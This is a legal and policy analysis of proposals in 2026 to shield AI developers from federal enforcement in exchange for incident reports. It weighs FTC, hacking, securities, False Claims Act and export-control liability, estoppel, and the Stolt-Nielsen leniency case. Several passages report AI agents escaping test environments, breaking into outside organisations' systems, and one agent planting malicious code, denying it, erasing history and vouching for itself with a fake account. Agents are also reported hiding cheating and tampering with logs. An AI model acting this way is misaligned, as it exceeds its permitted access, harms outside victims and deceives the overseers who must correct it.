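# Protecting AI developers from federal enforcement in exchange for cooperation

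## What the bargain is and why it was on offer in 2026

An enforcement shield is a promise by federal authorities to drop, reduce or not bring penalties against a company. US prosecutors and regulators have long made such promises, usually in return for something they could not easily get by force, such as a prompt confession or evidence against other firms. In this bargain, the company is an AI developer, a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains AI models and offers them to customers. In exchange for the shield, the developer hands over incident reports (accounts of events in which its AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm), opens itself to audit, or cooperates in some other way.

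In November and December 2026 the White House urged federal agencies to ease liability for companies that volunteer information about cyber incidents. Officials had AI-driven attacks in mind. It is less clear than some headlines suggest whether the offer covers AI developers or only the companies hit by such attacks.

### Information in exchange for protection

Developers hold information that the government lacks. When a model does something dangerous in a test, the records are on the developer's own servers, and only its employees can read them. A victim outside the company may discover a break-in without learning that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. In September, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration's new framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release.

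Developers fear that whatever they disclose will be used as evidence against them. An honest incident report sets out what happened, when staff noticed and what they failed to prevent, which is more or less what a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer would otherwise spend months trying to prove. The fear has some basis. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its public share offering, and that OpenAI already faced a class action over one of its incidents.

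A developer that finds an incident nobody else knows about takes on legal risk at once if it reports. If it keeps quiet, it faces a penalty only if somebody else finds out, though that penalty may be heavier. When discovery looks unlikely, silence is the safer choice. The government can change that by making reports less risky, which is the purpose of an enforcement shield, or by making silence riskier, with a duty to report and a penalty for developers that don't. The White House tried a threat in October and a promise in November. The promise depends largely on the threat, because an offer of lighter treatment is worth little to a company that expects no enforcement.

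Some critics want developers to face more legal liability. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR in September that the only way to reduce the harms was "robust legal liability", along with regulation and changing the race between developers, whose unsafe decisions harm the public. An enforcement shield removes part of that liability, so its defenders have to show that the reports are worth more than the deterrence lost. Whether they are depends on the shield's terms and on how much enforcers learn from the reports that they would not have learned anyway.

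### What each kind of protection does

Protection from enforcement takes several legal forms, and a company relying on one needs to know what a court would do if the official who granted it changed their mind.

*Immunity* is a legal bar to a claim or prosecution, and a court will apply it even if the enforcer changes its mind. Congress can create it by statute, as it did for some cyber information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) reports that the Act protects companies from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing. The Act does not excuse a company for the break-in that the shared data describe.

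A *safe harbour* protects anyone who meets conditions stated in advance. A small example is the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. It covers outside researchers who look for security flaws in the agency's own systems. If they make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, the agency will consider their research authorised. A researcher can read the conditions and decide whether to go ahead, without negotiating with the agency.

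*Forbearance* means that an enforcer chooses not to bring a case it could bring. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The statute did not change, so if the next attorney general took a different view, a researcher could point to the old announcement but would have no statutory defence. The announcement also resembles a safe harbour, since the department stated in advance whom it would protect. The labels can overlap because "safe harbour" describes how a company qualifies and "forbearance" describes how firmly the promise binds.

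*Leniency* is a reduced penalty for a violator that reports itself and cooperates. For example, an agency that could fine a developer $10 million for a break-in by one of its models might settle for $3 million because the developer reported it within days. The developer would still have a violation on its record.

A *use restriction* bars the government from using reported information as evidence against the reporter, though the government may still punish the conduct using other evidence. A similar rule protects witnesses in federal court. When a court orders a witness to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination, prosecutors may not use the testimony, or leads from it, in a criminal case against that witness. Lawyers call this "use immunity", which is a confusing name because prosecutors may still bring the case with evidence from an independent source.

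Press accounts of the White House plan mix these terms. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) describes a safe harbour as a promise that information a company volunteers in good faith will not create legal or regulatory exposure for it. Read strictly, that is a use restriction. Stan also writes that a company could gain protection from legal exposure arising from the incident itself, which is a much larger promise. If the victim of a break-in had its own server logs, for example, investigators could use them to build a case and punish the developer under a use restriction, but not under protection for the incident.

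### Government enforcement and private lawsuits

A company that has caused harm can face a penalty by four routes. Federal authorities control three of them.

| Route | Who brings the case | Who decides | What the company can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Federal prosecutors | A court, on proof beyond reasonable doubt | Fines, probation and a conviction; individual staff can go to prison |
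| Civil enforcement | The Justice Department or an agency, as plaintiff | A court, usually on what is more likely than not | Money penalties, and court orders to stop or change conduct |
| Administrative | An agency, under its own procedures | The agency, with later review by a court | Fines where a statute allows them, orders, loss of a licence |
| Private lawsuit | Injured people or businesses | A court, usually on what is more likely than not | Damages, and court orders |

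One event can set off all four. The class action against OpenAI shows why the last row matters. As Duball describes it, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the suit in a California state court, partly under a California statute on computer access. They argue that OpenAI cannot use its AI's autonomy as a defense. The suit would continue even if every federal agency promised to take no action against OpenAI, and state attorneys general would still be free to enforce state law.

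In March 2026 the White House also sent Congress a framework that would shield developers from private lawsuits and preempt, or displace, state laws on their liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The framework would not by itself stop a federal prosecutor, so a developer that wanted full protection would also need a shield from federal enforcement. News reports call both kinds of protection "liability" relief, but the framework needed an act of Congress, whereas an agency can offer some forms of enforcement shield on its own authority.

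### From the July break-in to the October warning

The incidents behind the bargain involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little or no human direction. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. EconoTimes reported that Hugging Face said an intrusion by an autonomous agent had reached its production infrastructure, a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials.

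Anthropic then disclosed that its models had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to production systems at three organisations, according to an early September report in the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for several weeks, along with its own cyber testing and some higher-risk training. The newsletter also described evaluation runs, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real internet targets. One agent made a lengthy attempt to slip malicious software into a real open-source project, then denied it, tried to erase the history and used a fake account to vouch for its own code.

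Late disclosure matters more to the case for a bargain than the break-ins themselves. Reuters reported, in text published as The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), that OpenAI and other AI firms went on to admit to further escapes by their agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found the incident. The delays fit the theory that developers keep quiet for fear of legal consequences, but a company may also be slow to notice an incident, or may want to avoid embarrassment before a product launch or a share offering. An enforcement shield helps only with the legal fear, and it doesn't help when managers already have the information and do not act on it. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

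The administration was not offering relief in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused a liability exemption for AI companies. His refusal did not rule out an enforcement shield, because a shield can depend on a company's reporting, while a general exemption would cover the company whether or not it reported anything. But the refusal does show how much the administration's attitude in September differed from its attitude in November.

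On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend), give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, accept assessment by outside parties, and have an independent board committee review internal reports on these controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. The accord was therefore only half of a bargain, because the companies made commitments but the government set no penalty for breaking them and offered no legal protection for keeping them.

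Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar and head of the group, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Names Intelligence Chief Clayton as AI Czar, to Head Task Force* (2026). Its other leaders were defence undersecretary Emil Michael, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency. Michael took charge of building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

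In mid-October the four warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The quoted warning named no statute or penalty, so developers could not tell what would happen to them if they stayed silent. Around the same time, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

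The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability" among other subjects. The task force did not take up new laws or rules, so the October threat depended on whatever powers the agencies already had.

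### What the November meeting offered, and to whom

On 12 November the task force met again and turned to easing liability. Accounts differ on who would benefit.

According to a Reuters report published by The Express Tribune, an administration statement said that Michael described progress on national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share what they know about cybersecurity. It also said the members discussed how to encourage critical-infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The report mentions legal relief only for the infrastructure providers. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) makes the same distinction, but perhaps only because both accounts rely on the administration's statement.

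In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland (2026) described a firmer outcome from the meeting, reporting that task force officials had recommended that agencies ease liability. The headline also described the subject differently, as "AI disclosure", which could equally mean disclosure by AI developers or, for example, by a bank attacked by somebody else's AI.

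Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the fullest description of the recommendation, which comes from a newsletter by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to this summary, the task force recommended limiting regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and argued that advances in AI may have made existing cybersecurity standards outdated. It urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also called for less duplication in reporting requirements and stronger protection for infrastructure operators from punitive regulatory or administrative action.

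These accounts establish that the task force wanted relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, particularly infrastructure operators, but not that it wanted relief for a developer whose own model carried out the attack. The phrase about companies that report voluntarily and in good faith could include such a developer, but neither the Reuters account nor the summary of CSIS's newsletter says that the task force meant it that way, and the administration's statement dealt with developers separately, under reporting standards. The relief was regulatory, and CSIS's description doesn't mention criminal charges or private lawsuits.

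The meeting itself did not protect anybody either. EconoTimes observed that Reuters had described possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. "Recommended" is stronger than "discussed", but a recommendation to an agency takes effect only if the agency acts on it. The White House followed up with a memo to the agencies dated 7 December.

The July break-in shows why the missing definition matters. Hugging Face was plainly a company affected by an AI-driven attack. OpenAI was too, in a sense, since its models compromised part of its own research infrastructure on their way out. If an agency adopted the November wording unchanged, OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a prompt, voluntary report qualified the company for relief, and the agency could reply that the relief was for victims. Both readings are plausible, and a developer deciding whether to report would not know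 which one the agency would choose.

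## Listing the federal claims and who controls each one

An enforcement shield protects a developer only against the claims it covers, and no single official controls all of those claims. Anyone drafting a shield therefore needs a list of claims before writing terms. Five federal laws matter most to an AI developer whose model does damage or whose statements about safety turn out to be wrong. The civil penalties below are the inflation-adjusted amounts agencies set in 2025. All amounts apply per violation except the False Claims Act's damages.

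| Claim | Who brings it | What they must prove | Maximum penalty for a company | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive acts (section 5 of the FTC Act) | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | *Unfair:* substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. *Deceptive:* a material claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually none for a first violation; $53,088 for breaking an order or knowingly breaking a rule | The FTC's commissioners, by vote |
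| Hacking (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | Federal prosecutors | For most offences, intentional access to a computer without authorisation | $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more; staff can go to prison | The Justice Department, for the charge; victims can still sue |
| Misleading investors (securities laws) | SEC; prosecutors for crimes | A material false statement or omission, made with intent or recklessness; negligence is enough for some claims | *Civil:* $1,182,251, or the company's gain if that is more. *Criminal:* $25 million | The SEC and the Justice Department, each for its own case; investors can still sue |
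| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, or a whistleblower suing in the government's name | A false claim for federal money that mattered to payment, made knowingly or recklessly | Three times the government's loss, plus $14,308 to $28,619 per claim | The Justice Department, after a court hearing if a whistleblower has sued and objects |
| Export controls | Commerce Department; prosecutors for crimes | *Civil:* an export without a required licence, whatever the intent. *Criminal:* a wilful violation | *Civil:* $374,474, or twice the transaction's value if that is more. *Criminal:* $1 million | Commerce and the Justice Department, each for its own case |

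### Why a first FTC violation usually costs nothing

Section 5 of the FTC Act is the broadest of these claims. It lets the FTC order a company to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, but the company generally faces civil penalties only if it violates an order against it, knowingly breaks one of the agency's rules, or knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. None of these obviously fits a developer whose agent escapes for the first time. The usual result would be an order, which typically lasts 20 years.

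A company that violates an FTC order can face large financial penalties. Facebook accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order.

The FTC used to get around this problem with section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction. For decades, judges read that section as also letting them order defendants to repay money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday-lending case in which the lower court had ordered the defendants to pay $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that section 13(b) does not authorize such orders. The FTC can still seek money for consumers under section 19, but if the company has not broken a rule, the agency must first win an administrative order and then convince a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct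 was dishonest or fraudulent. A false claim about safety testing might meet that standard, but carelessness about a test environment probably would not.

An FTC promise not to act against a first-time violator spares it an investigation, a possible order and the higher penalties that later violations would bring under that order. A company that remembers Facebook's penalty for violating an earlier order may value that highly. But the FTC has no power to fine a first-time violator, so it cannot offer a large reduction in a fine, and a developer deciding whether to keep quiet will know this.

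### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. Accounts of when the probe began conflict. An agency spokesperson said that the FTC had opened it in the summer (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). A senior official told the *New York Post* that Chairman Andrew Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", but also that it began before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also places the start before the incident. The probe covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as well as the developers.

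On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations later and to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but would not comment further on the investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Reporters had described no complaint or settlement by early December.

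The request for marketing materials suggests a deception theory, in which the agency compares what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff were doing. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the accord. A company that publicly promises to monitor its models and then doesn't may have deceived people who relied on the promise.

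An unfairness claim would address the break-ins directly. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, because it helps companies avoid responsibility for outcomes they caused. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also thought existing consumer-protection and product-liability law should be tried before Congress wrote new laws.

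This position is compatible with Ferguson's dissent as a commissioner in 2024, when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury, and that the agency was punishing a developer for what other people might do with a general-purpose tool. The FTC later vacated its order against Rytr. In the July break-in, by contrast, OpenAI was running the agents itself and the intrusion had already happened. Injury to consumers would be harder to establish because the direct victim was a business. The agency would probably have to show harm to the business's users or treat the business itself as a consumer.

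The investigation also reduces what the government would gain by offering a shield, because a company under subpoena must hand over the documents the FTC requests with or without a promise of leniency. Voluntary reports are still useful when the agency does not know what to ask for or needs the information within days. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble calling an incident report "voluntary" if it repeats what they must already give the FTC.

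### Proving intent when nobody told the agent to break in

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have an easy case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, the result reads like an indictment with a confession in it. The substitution matters because prosecutors normally hold a company criminally liable by attributing an employee's acts and intent to it, and an AI agent is not an employee.

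Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Some CFAA offences require only recklessness about the damage, but they still require intentional access. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the current statute. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, found other legal experts who thought a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden.

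The counter-argument, which Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, made to Johnson, is that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its model was capable of one. But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent is inside a particular company's server. Prosecutors might establish that second kind of knowledge through wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that switched off its alerts after two escapes would be at risk under that test, but one that merely built a poor test environment would not.

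Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, sorts cases by what the user asked for. If the user told the agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the user's intent is enough to prove criminal intent. If the user gave a broad goal to an agent with known hacking ability, the case may depend on whether a break-in was foreseeable. If the agent did something that neither developer nor operator could have anticipated, criminal intent is hard to prove unless someone ignored earlier warnings or disabled controls. A June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases involving AI-enabled intrusions, but it didn't change the elements of the offense.

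Congress could change the federal claims. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes the bill as an expansion of the CFAA. Supporters argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since computer-crime laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Ohm wants strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

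Two other proposals would make private lawsuits easier. The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product-liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Their prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's stance as at odds with much of his party and with the White House. If the Hawley–Murphy bill passed, a promise not to prosecute would become far more valuable because developers would face a realistic risk of prosecution.

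### Investors, government contracts and exports

The remaining three claims have larger penalties than section 5 but apply only in particular circumstances.

Securities law covers what a company tells investors. A developer that sells shares while claiming its safeguards work, knowing they have failed, risks a fraud case. Public companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident to the SEC within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC defines such an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and data, so a company may not have to report damage its AI agent does only to someone else's server. It may still need to tell investors if it expects heavy costs.

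The False Claims Act matters to developers that sell to the government. If a contract requires certain security controls and the developer bills for the work knowing it lacks them, each invoice can be a false claim, even if no break-in occurs. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million over allegations that it sold agencies systems with security flaws. The former employee who started the case received $1.9 million of that. Whistleblowers generally get 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery, so an engineer who knows about a hidden incident at a federal contractor has a strong reason to file a case even if every agency would rather cooperate with the company.

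Export controls apply when restricted technology goes abroad or reaches a foreign national without a licence. They are rarely relevant to a break-in, but the government has already used them on AI models. Representative Lieu's office says the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of the models' hacking ability. A developer that gave a prohibited user access under such restrictions could face a civil penalty even if it meant no harm.

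### Claims that federal officials cannot waive

Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas. They alleged that the company misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Mills reports that California's attorney general opened an inquiry in response to the agent break-ins.

Three states have laws specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York RAISE Act* (The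 Paypers, 2026) reports that a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says that the Illinois law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The deadlines in all three laws apply only to "critical safety incidents", which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises as events with more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. By that account OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' break-ins, though the deception clause might cover some of them. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that OpenAI's agents had spent days hiding their cheating and had tried to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats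 From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). California excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply.

Private victims can also sue under the CFAA for compensation and an injunction if they have at least $5,000 in losses over a year. Alston & Bird point to Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts after Amazon had told it to stop. The trial court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The case is less helpful to a stranger whose server an agent breaks into, because Amazon had given an express warning and such a victim usually has not.

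State law may offer an easier route. Ohm told the Senate that negligence and product-liability claims could apply, and a new California law generally bars defendants from avoiding liability solely because their AI acted autonomously. The California suit over the Hugging Face break-in seeks an injunction rather than damages, and OpenAI calls it "completely without merit". Hugging Face itself chose not to sue. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it also remains unsettled whether developers or their customers are responsible for a model's behaviour.

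An American promise would not bind foreign regulators either. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Foreign enforcement is a practical concern because OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website.

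### One case: a test agent enters a stranger's network

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills in an environment it believes is sealed. The model finds a flaw, reaches the internet, logs in to a small payroll company with a stolen password and copies the records of 2,000 workers. The developer's staff notice on the third day and shut the model down. The developer has never had an escape before, and it states on its website that it runs such tests in isolation.

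The FTC could claim that the statement about isolation was deceptive, if it mattered to customers, or that the exposure of payroll records was unfair. Either claim would probably lead to an order without a fine. If the same thing happened again under that order, and a court counted each worker as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be 2,000 × $53,088, or about $106 million. A court would probably award much less.

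Prosecutors have a weak case for the first two days, because no human knew about the access. Their case gets stronger on the third day if managers had left the agent running to see what it would do, because the later access would start to look knowing. The developer's own incident report would supply the crucial dates, so a restriction on how the report can be used may matter more to the developer than a general promise of lenient treatment.

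The securities claim depends on whether the developer was selling shares and whether the incident would matter to investors, which one small break-in probably would not. The False Claims Act applies only if the developer had a federal contract and had misrepresented the controls that failed. Export controls apply only if restricted technology crossed a border or reached a foreign national.

Suppose the payroll company has spent $60,000 on investigators. It can sue for negligence regardless of what the federal agencies decide, and it would learn whom to sue from a public incident report. State attorneys general can bring their own consumer-protection cases. The frontier-AI laws probably don't require an incident report unless the agent hid its actions in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

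Even complete protection from federal enforcement would spare this developer only an FTC order without a fine and a prosecution that experienced lawyers do not expect. The protection would be worth much more to a developer that is already under an FTC order, or one that has had several earlier escapes and cannot easily claim ignorance. This is a problem for the bargain, because the offer appeals most to the companies with the worst records and least to a company deciding whether to report its first incident.

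## Checking whether an official can keep the promise

A developer that hands over an incident report cannot take it back. The official who promised lenient treatment may leave within months, while the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty or charge a federal crime. For a break-in in July 2026, that period would run until July 2031, two and a half years into the next president's term.

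Federal officials have broad power to decline a case but can do little to stop a successor from bringing it. The main exception is an agreement about specific conduct, once the company has carried out its side. Courts have held prosecutors to such agreements, though in one important case the court did so only after an indictment.

### The power to leave a case alone

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion and supplied standards that a judge can apply.

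Anyone who wants a court to order enforcement must also have standing, which means a personal injury that the court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged guidelines that told immigration officers whom to arrest first, arguing that federal statutes required more arrests. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the states lacked standing, so it did not decide whether they had read the statutes correctly. A party ordinarily has no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes somebody else. The same rule would apply to the victim of an AI break-in who asked a court to make the Justice Department charge the developer.

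Both decisions leave room to challenge an extreme policy. *Chaney* left open the possibility of a challenge to a policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication" of an agency's duties, a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*. In *Texas*, the Court said the analysis might also change if the executive abandoned enforcement entirely or granted legal benefits along with non-enforcement. The Court has not explained where the line falls. Its mixed signals, collected in the law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, include calling prosecutorial discretion "absolute" in some cases and warning agencies in others not to disregard their statutory responsibilities. A shield for developers that report particular incidents falls well short of abdication, though a promise never to apply the anti-hacking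 statute to any AI company would come much closer.

An agency cannot change the law by deciding not to enforce it. The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. When the Environmental Protection Agency started to regulate greenhouse gases, it greatly raised those thresholds to avoid requiring permits for huge numbers of small sources. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change the thresholds in the statute. Declining to enforce them would not have fully protected the small sources either, because private citizens can sue under the Act. Similarly, a federal promise not to enforce a law against an AI developer would not stop private citizens from suing where that law allows it.

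How long the protection lasts also matters. If an agency treated the 12 months of flexibility in the White House's November recommendation as a pause in enforcement, it could penalise a company in the thirteenth month for an incident the company had already reported. The company would be much safer if the agency promised never to penalise it for that incident.

### Relying on an official's advice

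In private dealings, someone who misleads another person into relying on their word may lose the right to go back on it. This rule, called estoppel, rarely works against the federal government.

In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could bill for certain salaries. The insurer wrongly said yes, and the government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Supreme Court ruled for the government because the provider had relied on spoken advice from an insurer without authority to settle the question, and had lost only money it should never have received. The Court left open whether estoppel might bind the government in a stronger case.

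In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff gave him an outdated answer, he worked overtime, and he lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an act of Congress. That reasoning doesn't strictly apply to a developer resisting a fine, because the developer is not asking the Treasury for money. But the justices also noted that they had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government they had reviewed. Lower courts usually require proof of misconduct by the official before they apply estoppel, and a change of policy would not be enough.

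Companies have a better defence when an official told them that their conduct was lawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors used an 1899 statute to charge a company with discharging waste into a river. For decades the Army Corps of Engineers had published regulations suggesting that the statute covered only waste that obstructed ships. The Supreme Court held that the statute covered other waste too. But it also held that the company must have a chance to show that the regulations had misled it, because it would be unfair to convict someone for following the government's published reading of the law.

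The defence protects reasonable reliance on advice about what the law allows. It gives much weaker support to a company that heard "this is illegal, but we won't prosecute", because that company knew it was breaking the law. The defence is also better suited to conduct that comes after the advice. It could help a developer that built its test environment to an agency's published specification and whose model then escaped. It would not help much with an ordinary incident report, where the promise came after the break-in. In that case the promise led the developer to confess, and courts protect that kind of reliance through a separate line of cases about deals between prosecutors and suspects.

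### How Stolt-Nielsen lost its leniency and won it back

The best-known of these cases involving a company is that of Stolt-Nielsen, which shipped liquid chemicals by tanker and had divided up customers with two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. In early 2002 its general counsel found a memo suggesting this, resigned, and sued. The company adopted a new compliance policy that March. Late in the year it approached the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which grants leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess.

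The Division and the company signed an agreement on 15 January 2003. According to the judge's opinion that ended the case, *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A.* (Kauffman, 2007), the Division promised not to prosecute the company for anything it had done in the cartel before that date. The company promised full cooperation and stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel once it discovered the activity. The Division's lawyers drafted the agreement but did not define the date of discovery.

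Stolt-Nielsen's staff then handed over their evidence. One executive, Richard Wingfield, supplied his personal journals and a combined list of the customers the cartel had allocated. The Division used the company's cooperation to obtain fines of $42.5 million from Odfjell and $19.5 million from Jo Tankers, and three of the rivals' executives went to prison. Kauffman found that prosecutors could not have convicted any company in the industry without that help.

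Less than three months after signing the deal, the Division told Stolt-Nielsen that it had evidence that the company had taken part in the cartel well after March 2002. It suspended the agreement. Officers arrested Wingfield in June 2003, and the Division formally revoked leniency the next March. Neither the company nor its executives had a chance to answer the allegations first.

Stolt-Nielsen went to court before prosecutors could indict it. A trial judge found that the company had not breached the agreement and ordered the Division to honour it, but in 2006 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the ruling. It held that the separation of powers stopped a court from forbidding an indictment in advance, so the company would have to wait for the charge and then raise the agreement as a defence. A grand jury indicted the company that September.

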